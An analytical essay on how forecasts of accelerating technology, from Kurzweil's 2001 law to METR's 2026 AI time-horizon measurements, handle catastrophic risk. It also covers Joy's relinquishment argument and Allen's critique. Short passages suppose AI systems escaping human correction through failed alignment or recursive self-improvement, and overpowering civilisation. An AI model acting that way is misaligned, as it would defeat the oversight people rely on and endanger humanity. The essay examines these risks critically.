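# Technological optimism and catastrophic risk: how forecasts of accelerating technology treat the dangers that grow with it

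## What the dispute is about, and the terms it uses

Technological optimism is the view that advancing technology will, on balance, make human life much better. Some optimists extrapolate from past progress. They observe that some technology has improved at a constant or rising percentage rate for years, assume that this will continue, and work out what will become possible and when. The benefits they predict include cures for most diseases, cheap energy and great wealth. An acceleration narrative is an account of the future based on such a trend. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published the best-known early version, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, in 2001. More recent versions mostly concern artificial intelligence.

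Other people accept the same trend and conclude that it makes a catastrophe more likely. The two sides disagree about whether a writer who extrapolates a trend to predict cures and wealth must, to be consistent, also extrapolate it to predict danger.

Both camps often start from the same chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It plots how long a task AI models can complete against each model's release date, and the curve climbs steeply. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, observes that some people who share the chart see existential risks in it, while others see a utopia of economy-wide automation. Witkin thinks it supports neither view. The existential-risk reading gained support in November 2026, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had sped up. Paul Christiano, a board member of the rival developer OpenAI who was speaking for himself,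 saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) includes his statement and several like it, but adds that most people who fear such disasters still expect them a few years away, if at all.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage over equal periods. Its doubling time $T$ is the time it takes to double, so a quantity that starts at $Q_0$ reaches $Q_0 \times 2^{t/T}$ after time $t$.

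Suppose AI systems can now complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. It would reach 8 hours after one year, 64 after two, and 512 after three, which is about three months of full-time work. If it doubled every six months instead, it would reach only 64 hours after three years, which is about a week and a half of full-time work and one-eighth of the earlier result.

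Forecasters who look at the same data can disagree by years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Quickly, There's No Time* about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. He thinks it could arrive in 2027, and that a sound plan has to work whether or not it does.

An error in the starting level affects a forecast much less than an error in the growth rate. If today's systems can manage only six minutes of work, not an hour, a forecast with a four-month doubling time slips by about 13 months but is otherwise unchanged. Much of the argument over AI measurements is about which of these two errors the measurements contain.

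Some acceleration narratives assume that the growth rate itself rises. The usual mechanism for AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, and each doubling comes sooner than the last.

### The measured pace of AI in late 2026

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. In its January re-estimate, METR (2026) put the horizon's doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole series of models and at 130.8 days for the period since 2023. The main caveat is that the test is running out of hard tasks. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and gave confidence intervals that often span a factor of two in both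 directions.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026), found that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans matters less for the trend than for any single model's score. METR treats each task's human completion time as known, although it sometimes rests on a few attempts or on an estimate. Including that uncertainty in the calculation changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress at the recent pace. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR used stronger human testers on the harder tasks, which would bias the estimated doubling time.

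Another criticism is about what the horizon measures. In May 2026, when the leading model's horizon had reached sixteen hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, wrote that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that the curve for 80% success has the same general shape but is much lower. METR has since responded to part of this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented its new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the added tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially,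 but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

The other widely used measure is the Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*|

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Since late 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, compared with the previous record of 169. That is above the trend, though Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call it "just one data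 point".

The index's main weakness is that its points don't correspond to anything outside the scale. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR tested, about five points went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that conversion, fourteen points a year would mean a doubling roughly every four months, close to METR's figure. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the conversion comes from METR's data. Epoch has also changed its statistical method, and Barry (2026) argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new one gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

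It is harder to settle whether the pace is now rising. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports their central estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Naam objects that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. Outsiders can do little to decide between these explanations because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D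 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Naam's larger objection is that benchmarks overstate what AI does at work. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI, he calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure. If that gap is constant, it amounts to five doublings, or a delay of about 20 months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would mean that the doubling time is longer at work than on the benchmark.

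His evidence for the widening covers June to October 2026 at one company, where researchers may well have changed which tasks they delegate, so it seems too limited to support a long forecast. The same company's figures also show quick improvement. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that between March and October its agents went from completing 23% to 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

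### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and the step from capability to harm

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the deaths of a large share of humanity. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a third of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be existential even if it killed few people.

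More capable technology can raise both risks through accidents. As a system improves, people give it more consequential work and check less of what it does. In October 2026, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of use ran $23,000 worth of agent work a day at list prices, about twice the September figure, and presumably nobody read all of the output.

Misuse is a separate worry, because when a capability becomes cheap, people who want to do harm can afford it too. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch's researchers found a freely downloadable model could build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

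Loss of control could happen without a malicious user if alignment failed in a system too capable for anyone to correct or switch off. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones, expects that systems that had gone through a full cycle of self-improvement could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

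None of these harms follows from a trend in capability alone. Cotra's statement is about what such systems could do, so concluding that there would be a conflict requires a further premise. Misuse requires a person with both access and intent, and defenders who fail to stop them. Accidents become catastrophic only if reliability and oversight lag behind the importance of the work.

Forecasts of the benefits need further premises too. After a model designs a promising drug, someone still has to test it, win approval for it, manufacture it and get it to patients before it can cure anyone. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into everyday use, can take decades. If the trend holds, it can give only the date at which a cure or a weapon becomes technically possible. A writer applies a double standard by assuming that the cure will follow from that date but demanding proof of every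 intermediate step before taking the weapon seriously.

One prediction may still be stronger than the other. An optimist can argue that millions of people work to cure diseases while very few want to start a plague, and that laws and markets favour the first group. A pessimist can reply that a cure has to go through trials and factories, whereas an attacker needs no approval and may need to succeed only once. A forecast can openly include these arguments about the further premises.

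### Four ways of treating the danger

A writer might predict from current trends that within ten years AI will do the work of an entire drug-discovery laboratory, and that deaths from disease will then fall by half. The same knowledge of biology could also help someone design a pathogen. Writers in the acceleration debate deal with that possibility in four ways.

In a joint forecast, the writer uses the same trend to predict both a pathogen and medicines, and gives each a size, a date or a probability. Readers can then compare the two predictions and later check them.

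In separate treatment, a writer may acknowledge the danger, even at length and with evident concern, but leaves it out of the forecast. The writer uses the trend to predict when cures will arrive but does not apply it to the pathogen, so the reader learns when to expect the benefit and gets no comparable estimate of the harm.

A writer who makes an offset claim accepts that the danger is real but holds that defences will grow at least as fast, for example because AI will also design vaccines and detect outbreaks. The growth rate of defences needs its own evidence. If the means of attack doubled every four months and the means of defence every six, attack would gain an eightfold advantage in three years. Even if the two grew at the same rate, the outcome would also depend on the offence–defence balance, which compares the resources needed to cause a harm with those needed to prevent it.

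Denial is the position that the trend produces no catastrophic danger that needs a response. Its defenders might argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle to making a pathogen, or that software has no motives and so cannot turn on anyone. Such arguments can be right, and they deserve the same scrutiny as the forecasts of danger. Naam and Witkin instead dispute the trend or what it measures. If they are correct, the dates for cures and wealth that are based on the trend become as doubtful as those for disasters.

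To place an essay among these positions, readers need to know which trend the writer extrapolates and whether, and by what steps, the writer thinks danger follows from it. A fall in the price of computing and a rise in benchmark scores support different predictions, and neither measures progress in making vaccines. Predictions also differ in how specific they are. Christiano's warning has a date but only a loose probability, "reasonable chance", while a general warning that technology is dangerous has neither, and no later event could count against it. A writer who expects something such as better defences, regulation or a slower pace to cancel the danger should explain why it will arrive in time.

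The word "optimist" is also ambiguous because someone can be optimistic about what technology makes possible and pessimistic about what will happen. The statement that AI could cure most diseases within a decade is compatible with a high probability of catastrophe in the same decade, since it describes a possible future without estimating how likely it is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written at length about how much good AI could do if things go right, and in 2026 he publicly called on the leading developers to slow down.

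## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, 2001 to 2024

Kurzweil (2006) traces his interest in forecasting to his work as an inventor, because a new product has to suit the market in the year it is finished. By the turn of the century he was extending the same kinds of trend over a hundred years. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argued that technology improves exponentially and that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Kurzweil expected most of his readers to live to see what he called the Singularity, a period of change so fast that it would break the continuity of human history.

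### The argument from computing

Kurzweil's argument starts with positive feedback. Engineers use the computers they have to design better ones, so each generation of tools shortens the wait for the next. Success also attracts money, which speeds up the work further. He sees the same acceleration in biological evolution, where the first steps took billions of years and the major changes of the Cambrian explosion took only tens of millions.

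Growth of this kind usually runs into a limit, as when rabbits reach a new continent, multiply and then run short of food. Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology, or "paradigm", reaches such a limit. Its performance follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then hardly at all. He claims that when one paradigm levels off, engineers switch to a new one and the overall trend continues. Computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors that fit on a chip, to end by 2019, and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

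Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 famous twentieth-century calculators and computers, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, growth at a constant percentage rate gives a straight line, but his points curve upward, a pattern he calls double exponential growth. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

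He also offers a small mathematical model. Let $W$ be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and $N$ the amount people spend on computation. Computing power per dollar is proportional to $W$, and people gain knowledge in proportion to the total computing they do, so

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = kNW$$

where $k$ is a constant. If spending stays level, knowledge grows exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, as $N = e^{nt}$, the solution is

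$$W(t) = W_0 \exp\left(\frac{k}{n}\left(e^{nt}-1\right)\right)$$

which is one exponential inside another. Kurzweil makes a slip here. The formula he prints as the solution simplifies to an exponential with $t^2$ in the exponent, which grows more slowly than a double exponential. The curve he fits to his data is a real double exponential, however, so his dates do not depend on the slip. For the year $y$, it gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as

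$$10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(y-1900)/100}\,-\,11}$$

Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. He projects that $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023, and as much as all human brains combined in about 2049.

Kurzweil's curve can now be checked against a figure he gave in an interview, TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025). He put Nvidia's latest chip at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, so $1,000 buys $5 \times 10^{14}$ calculations per second. The 2001 formula gives $5 \times 10^{16}$ for 2025, a hundred times more. It predicted the actual level for about 2019, so the forecast was roughly six years early. Measured from the formula's value for 2000, computing per dollar has doubled about every 17 months on average, while the forecast required about 12. Exponential growth continued, but these figures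 show no sign that it kept speeding up. The comparison is rough because the transcript is machine-made and because Kurzweil's projections for 2000 onwards assumed a type of calculation suited to neural networks, which he thought was at least 100 times cheaper than the conventional type.

A bigger difficulty is extending the claim from computing to technology in general. Kurzweil gives other examples of exponential growth, including DNA sequencing. Early critics of the Human Genome Project calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed of the time, but the scientists finished slightly ahead of their fifteen-year schedule. His most famous numbers, however, are for the overall rate of progress, which he says doubles every decade. He bases this on the shrinking intervals between major innovations such as fire, the wheel and the World Wide Web. The result depends on which innovations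 a historian counts, and there is no agreed unit for adding them up.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil predicts that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and that the first 100 years' worth will take 25 calendar years. Both figures follow if the rate doubles every decade and each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end. The first decade then contributes 20 years of progress and the second 40. The first five years of the third decade, at eight times the starting rate, contribute another 40, for a total of 100 in 25 years. Ten decades counted this way add up to 20,460 years of progress.

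This method overstates the total, because the rate reaches its closing value only on the last day of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the progress made in $T$ years is

$$\int_0^T 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\left(2^{T/10}-1\right)$$

Over a century, that comes to about 14,800 years of progress, the first 100 of which take about 30 calendar years. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Kurzweil's assumption; he does not print them.

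| | Kurzweil's figure | Each decade at its closing rate | Smooth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years needed for 100 years of progress | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| Progress in the 21st century, in years | 20,000 | 20,460 | 14,800 |
| Progress in the 20th century, in years | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| 21st century compared with the 20th | almost 1,000 times | 1,024 times | 1,024 times |

The correction lowers the headline number by about a quarter but does not change the last row, because ten doublings always multiply by 1,024. Kurzweil's figure of 25 years for the twentieth century is too high for a constant ten-year doubling time. It would fit if progress had doubled more slowly in the past, and he believes that the acceleration is itself increasing. If so, his total for the twenty-first century should be higher than the table shows.

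All these totals depend heavily on the assumed ten-year doubling time. With a doubling every twenty years, a century would bring only about 900 years of progress.

### The dangers Kurzweil names

Kurzweil discusses risk mainly in one section, "A Clear and Future Danger", which makes up 8.7% of the essay by character count. He begins with nuclear weapons, which he says are still numerous enough to kill every mammal on Earth. He then predicts that an ordinary college laboratory will soon be able to create pathogens more dangerous than those weapons.

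His other main concern is nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. They would be useful only in billions or trillions, and the cheapest way to make that many is to have them copy themselves. Kurzweil writes that if the mechanism limiting the copying failed, they would endanger everything physical, living or not. A government, an extremist group or one clever person could also put undetectable nanobots into a water supply to monitor or even control people's thoughts.

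The list leaves out superhuman artificial intelligence, although that is the centre of his forecast. Earlier in the essay, he says that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that people are wrong to think they could switch it off. He still expects the machines to seem like "transcendent servants" to people who choose not to merge with them. He argues that the machines will be part of human civilisation because humans will have designed them, partly by copying the brain, and because most people will merge with them. But a machine can be designed by humans without sharing their aims, and Kurzweil does not explain why these machines would share them.

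Kurzweil argues directly from his trend that the other dangers are technically possible. He often appeared in debates with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had called for giving up some of these technologies. The organisers cast Kurzweil as the optimist, but he usually defended Joy on this point. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress. But because the rate was doubling every decade, he said, a hundred years of progress at the current rate would take 25 years.

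That is very close to a joint forecast. It implies that self-replicating machines, with all the risks he describes, would be possible by about 2026, or about 2031 if the rate doubles smoothly. As of late 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a nanobot that can copy itself outside a laboratory, so the earlier date looks wrong, though the later one could still prove right.

Kurzweil is much more precise about benefits than about dangers. He predicted that nanobots would scan the brain from inside and create fully convincing virtual reality by 2030. He said average life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would rise by more than a year annually within ten years. He also calculated that share prices should triple if investors understood the trend, which would add $40 trillion to the world's wealth. The life-expectancy forecast clearly failed. In the United States, life expectancy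 hardly changed during the 2010s, while computing continued to get cheaper.

Kurzweil gives no comparable numbers for the dangers. He does not estimate how likely an engineered pandemic is or how many people it might kill. He writes of the overall balance only that he expects "the creative and constructive applications of this technology" to dominate, as he thinks they already do. In support, he argues that people of two centuries ago would have thought it mad to live with today's dangers, but that hardly anyone today would want to return to the poverty and disease of that time.

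The comparison is a good argument that technology has improved ordinary life, but it is much weaker as evidence about rare disasters, since a society can take a serious risk for decades and be lucky. Kurzweil's favourite evidence, the smooth curve of computing power, has the same limitation. In his 2005 lecture he pointed out that the Second World War killed fifty million people without slowing technological progress, and may have accelerated it. This supports his view that the trend is robust, but it also means that the curve can stay smooth through a catastrophe, so nobody can tell by extending it whether another one is coming.

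### Computer viruses as a test case for defence

Kurzweil proposes several protections. Researchers could agree never to build machines that replicate in the natural environment. Nanobots could lack their own copying instructions and have to request them from a secure central server, a design the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle calls the broadcast architecture. Kurzweil also wants regulators to oversee the work, police to use computer-assisted surveillance, and engineers to develop "immune" responses to each technology. He gives no dates or cost estimates for any of these.

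He cites the computer virus, which he describes as a new kind of self-replicating entity, as evidence that such protections can work. When viruses first appeared, some people feared they would destroy the networks they spread through. Instead, defences developed. Viruses still cause damage, but much less than the benefit people get from computers, and no one proposes to abandon the internet because of them.

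Kurzweil anticipates the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and thinks it strengthens his case. Because the harm is mild, more people are willing to write viruses and society puts less effort into stopping them. If defences work under those conditions, he argues, they should work better against something lethal, which fewer people would release and everyone would take very seriously.

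He may be right about motives and effort, but the analogy leaves out how defenders learn. Antivirus companies usually study a virus after it has infected some machines, then send an update to the rest within hours, at almost no cost per copy. The early victims of a computer virus can reinstall their software, but those of a lethal pathogen die, and a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture before it protects everyone else. Greater effort could shorten that delay considerably, but not to hours.

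Kurzweil's measure of success is also a problem, because it relies on averages and catastrophic risk depends on the worst case. He compares the damage from viruses with the benefits of computing, and on average the benefits are clearly larger. But a defence that stops 999 out of 1,000 attacks is excellent if each attack would make a company lose a day's work, and a failure if any one of them could kill a large share of humanity. The record he cites also ends in 2001, long before AI systems could find and exploit software flaws themselves.

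Two years later he turned the example into a general offset claim. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) reproduces his statement to the magazine CIO that defensive technologies "will grow along with the dangers". He added, "This is a race, and there is no alternative", which is more worried because a race can be lost.

Kurzweil's own law is the best support for the claim, because if all technology accelerates, vaccines, sensors and filters should too. But several of the defences on his list are laws, professional codes and inspections, which depend on institutions that do not become twice as fast every decade.

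### The later books and statements

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gave the subject a full chapter, "The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR" (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which here includes AI). The chapter takes up about 7% of the main text, a slightly smaller share than the subject had in the essay, but it covers more. It has a section on existential risks and one on protection from "unfriendly" strong AI, the danger missing from the 2001 list. Three of its main headings concern defence, and it ends with a programme for defending against GNR. In his endorsement of the book, Joy said that he and Kurzweil still differed on the balance between promise and peril.

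In his lecture of the same year, Kurzweil called containing the perils "the fundamental challenge facing human civilization". He had been writing about risk for years and had become more emphatic, but he had not charted the race between danger and defence as he had charted computing.

The title of Kurzweil's 2023 essay, *Don't delay AI development for large language models*, strongly suggests that he opposed calls for a pause. His next book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, came out in 2024. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he is more confident than before and predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". The book also has a chapter called "Peril". Leo Laporte, who interviewed Kurzweil for TWiT in 2025, said that the chapter discusses social dislocation and violence, which Kurzweil considers unlikely, and that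 the book calls for spreading the powers of AI widely enough to reflect the values of humanity as a whole.

In that interview Kurzweil kept to his earlier dates. He expects AI to match experts in every field by 2029, as he first predicted in 1999, and people to become a million times more intelligent by merging with it by 2045. He called the threats from AI "real and serious" but said AI was not an alien invasion, because people are creating it. He said developers must train it to mirror human reasoning and must keep improving the ethical ideals it reflects. The one harm he connected to the speed of change was disruption to jobs, which he said used to change slowly enough for people to adapt but will now change very quickly. This concerned him, though he thought society would get through it and end up better off.

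Kurzweil now based his optimism about the larger dangers on the history of nuclear weapons, rather than on the computer virus as before. After the bombing of two Japanese cities in 1945, he said, 99% of people would have expected nuclear war to happen again many times, and in the eighty years since it has not. This is better evidence than the virus in one way, because nuclear weapons were lethal from the start and the first failure could have left no chance to recover.

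Eighty years without a nuclear war is still a short record. If the chance of one had been 1% each year, there would have been a 45% chance of getting through those eighty years without one. The same yearly chance would make a nuclear war more likely than not over the following century. The record therefore rules out the most pessimistic predictions of 1945, but it is consistent with a risk that most people would find alarming. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, which helped governments keep them in a few hands. Kurzweil himself had warned in 2001 about pathogens from a college laboratory, and in the interview he welcomed the fact that everyone has access to AI.

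He was less definite about who should provide protection. He favoured "sensible regulation" across companies, but when Laporte asked whether safety was a role for government, he said he did not really have an answer. He preferred that people use AI from large companies, which have reputations to protect and can be held liable.

Kurzweil also said that 86% of the 147 predictions he had made in 1999 about 2009 came true within a year of their date. Readers may dispute his scoring, but he could attempt it because the predictions had dates. Nobody can score his prediction about defences in the same way because it has no date.

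### Paul Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen attacked the trend itself in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which he and his colleague Mark Greaves published in the magazine Technology Review in October 2011. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main idea, the "complexity brake", which holds that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more variation they find in it, and the harder it gets to understand. Kurzweil holds instead that knowledge makes the next discovery easier.

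AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. That software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen thought that none of these was likely to succeed by 2045. Neuroscience advances irregularly, through occasional discoveries such as the brain's ability to rewire itself, and he saw no sign that it was accelerating exponentially. Duplicating a brain would take more than a scan, because researchers would also have to know how its parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats Allen and Greaves's comparison with birds, whose flight an engineer could not simulate from anatomy alone. Allen thought that AI research was also far from building an equivalent from scratch and was subject to the same brake.

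Kurzweil replied within days. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read the 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written to answer criticisms like these. His reply, which also appears in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), compares technology to a gas. Individual projects may be irregular while the overall trend is smooth, just as no one can predict the path of a single molecule but the gas as a whole obeys precise laws. He also thought Allen had confused the end of a paradigm with the end of the trend. For example, engineers in the 1950s could shrink vacuum tubes only so far, and then transistors took over.

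Kurzweil had already addressed the complexity of the brain in the 2001 essay. He argued that the human genome contains about a billion bytes of information, much of it repetition, so the brain's initial design takes up roughly 100 million bytes, about the size of Microsoft Word at the time. He also calculated that if each neuron were a thousand times more complex than he assumed, computers would match the brain only about nine years later. A factor of a billion would mean a delay of about 24 years.

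These calculations deal with an error in the starting level, whereas Allen was mainly questioning the growth rate. If spending is constant, Kurzweil's equation for knowledge, $W$, is $dW/dt = kW$, which gives exponential growth. Suppose instead that problems get harder as people solve the easy ones, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional only to its square root, $dW/dt = k\sqrt{W}$. Then $W$ eventually grows like the square of time, with each doubling taking longer than the one before, and correcting the number of bytes in the genome would not make the growth exponential again.

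The gas analogy works well for computing prices, which follow a smooth trend through five paradigms, but there is no comparable measure for understanding the brain, so the analogy does not settle the question either. AI Impacts concludes that Allen's case has the same weakness. He said that progress was slow and that much remained to be understood, but without measurements of both, it is hard to say that researchers will fail to understand the brain by a given year.

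Events since 2011 have supported Kurzweil's dates more than the method he favored. He considered copying the brain's design the most promising way to create intelligent software. Developers instead built large language models by training neural networks on huge amounts of text, and did not need a detailed map of the brain. Allen called this option building from scratch. METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every few months is hard to reconcile with Allen's view that AI research would not improve quickly. But METR tests mostly software tasks, and Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 dates are still ahead.

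If Allen is right, both the benefits and the dangers will arrive later. If the rate of progress doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, the 100 years' worth of progress after 2001 would take about 43 years instead of 30. Self-replicating nanobots would arrive in about 2044 instead of 2031, the approximate date implied by Kurzweil's argument, and the medical uses that need them in large numbers would also be 13 years late. The delay would harm people waiting for cures, but it would give legislators and inspectors, who work at much the same speed whatever happens to computing, more time to prepare.

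Some dangers would not recede, however. Engineering a pathogen does not require understanding the brain, and nuclear weapons already exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book in *The Singularity Is Far*. He does not share the book's technological optimism, but he thinks attachment to particular technologies, such as the internal combustion engine, could cause civilisation to collapse, and that better technology is the only plausible remedy.

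## Joy and Bostrom: destructive power within reach of small groups

Bill Joy believed Kurzweil's forecast, and it frightened him. He met Kurzweil at a technology conference in the autumn of 1998 and listened to him argue with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil expected people to become robots or merge with them, and Searle thought this impossible because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered intelligent robots science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor and began to wonder what would follow if Kurzweil was right. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) concluded that the technologies Kurzweil looked forward to could wipe out humanity, and that people should stop developing the most dangerous of them.

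### Joy's premises

Joy wrote a long personal essay for the magazine Wired, with digressions on his childhood and the making of the atomic bomb. His argument has five premises:

1. The forecast is sound. Joy, who designed microprocessors, had expected Moore's law to run out around 2010. News of progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, convinced him that it could continue for another thirty years. By 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for the intelligent robots that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec expected.
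2. The products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one engineered organism or robot can become many.
3. Using them takes knowledge, and neither rare materials nor large facilities. Individuals and small groups could therefore cause destruction that used to require a state.
4. Companies develop them for profit. Governments built nuclear weapons in their own laboratories and could keep the results secret for a while, whereas commercial competition drives GNR forward in many places at once.
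5. Defensive shields would arrive too late, or would be as dangerous as the things they defended against.

Joy concludes that the only realistic alternative is relinquishment, which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy fears a different disaster from each technology. Genetic engineering could let an embittered biologist release a plague, as in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*. He fears that nanotechnology could produce "gray goo", tiny replicators that escape from a laboratory by accident and consume the living world. Robots might displace people without malice or accident. Moravec compared them to the North American mammals that crossed into South America when the Panama isthmus rose and eliminated almost all the marsupials there within a few thousand years. Robot industries would bid up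 the price of energy and land until people could no longer afford to live.

Joy supports the premise about shields least well of the five. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler proposed an "active shield", a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replies that such a shield could develop an autoimmune disorder and attack the biosphere itself. That fear is reasonable for a defence that has to be everywhere and able to destroy what it finds, but it does not apply to passive defences such as air filters, which cannot attack anything. For genetics and robotics, Joy mostly just asserts that the technologies are too powerful to defend against in the time available.

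Joy doesn't estimate the probability of extinction himself, but he cites two people who did. The philosopher John Leslie put it at 30% or more. Joy doesn't say what period this covers, but Leslie was writing about the next five centuries, so 30% corresponds to a hazard rate (the yearly probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet) of about 0.07%. If Leslie had meant a single century, the rate would be five times as high. Joy also cites Kurzweil, who thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", which leaves a chance of failure of up to almost half.

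Joy's article forecasts benefits and dangers together, though incompletely. He expects a single trend to produce longer lives, cures for most diseases and very cheap goods, but also the means of extinction. He gives dates for some of the technologies but takes his odds from other people.

### Replies to relinquishment

Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy six months later in *Promise and Peril*. He agreed that some relinquishment was right, but disagreed about its "granularity", meaning how much of a technology to give up. He would forbid specific designs, such as machines able to replicate in the wild, and leave the field of nanotechnology open.

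Kurzweil's reasons are partly practical. Engineers in many industries arrive at nanotechnology by making things smaller, so there is no single project for a government to cancel. Medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing. On this point he quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had argued that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. Joy had found merit in another passage by Kaczynski, about people drifting into dependence on machines. Kurzweil also argues that the research is too valuable to abandon. He says that abandoning it would mean telling cancer patients that their treatments had been cancelled because someone might misuse the science, and that it would be economic suicide for any country.

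Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment lacks a key safeguard against engineered pathogens, the danger he expected to come first. In his broadcast architecture, a central server would control the copying of nanobots, but he concedes that this is impossible in biology because an organism carries its own DNA. Until nanotechnology can replace DNA, he has only his more general protections against pathogens, such as regulation and surveillance.

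Kurzweil's best-known objection is that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. This is plausible for a government that wants a weapon badly enough to hide a laboratory, but less so for terrorists, who seldom do original research. They rely on published papers, commercial suppliers and university training, and a ban would reduce all of these. Terrorists might then be less dangerous, even with a larger share of the expertise, because there would be much less of it.

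Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, rejected relinquishment in his half of the exchange *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (Kurzweil, 2001). He argued that people are bad at judging where a technology is heading, so they should not give one up because of a prediction. He added that the ratio of good to evil uses follows the ratio of good to evil people, which hardly changes. Even if that is true, it does not answer Joy's concern about how much damage each evil person can do.

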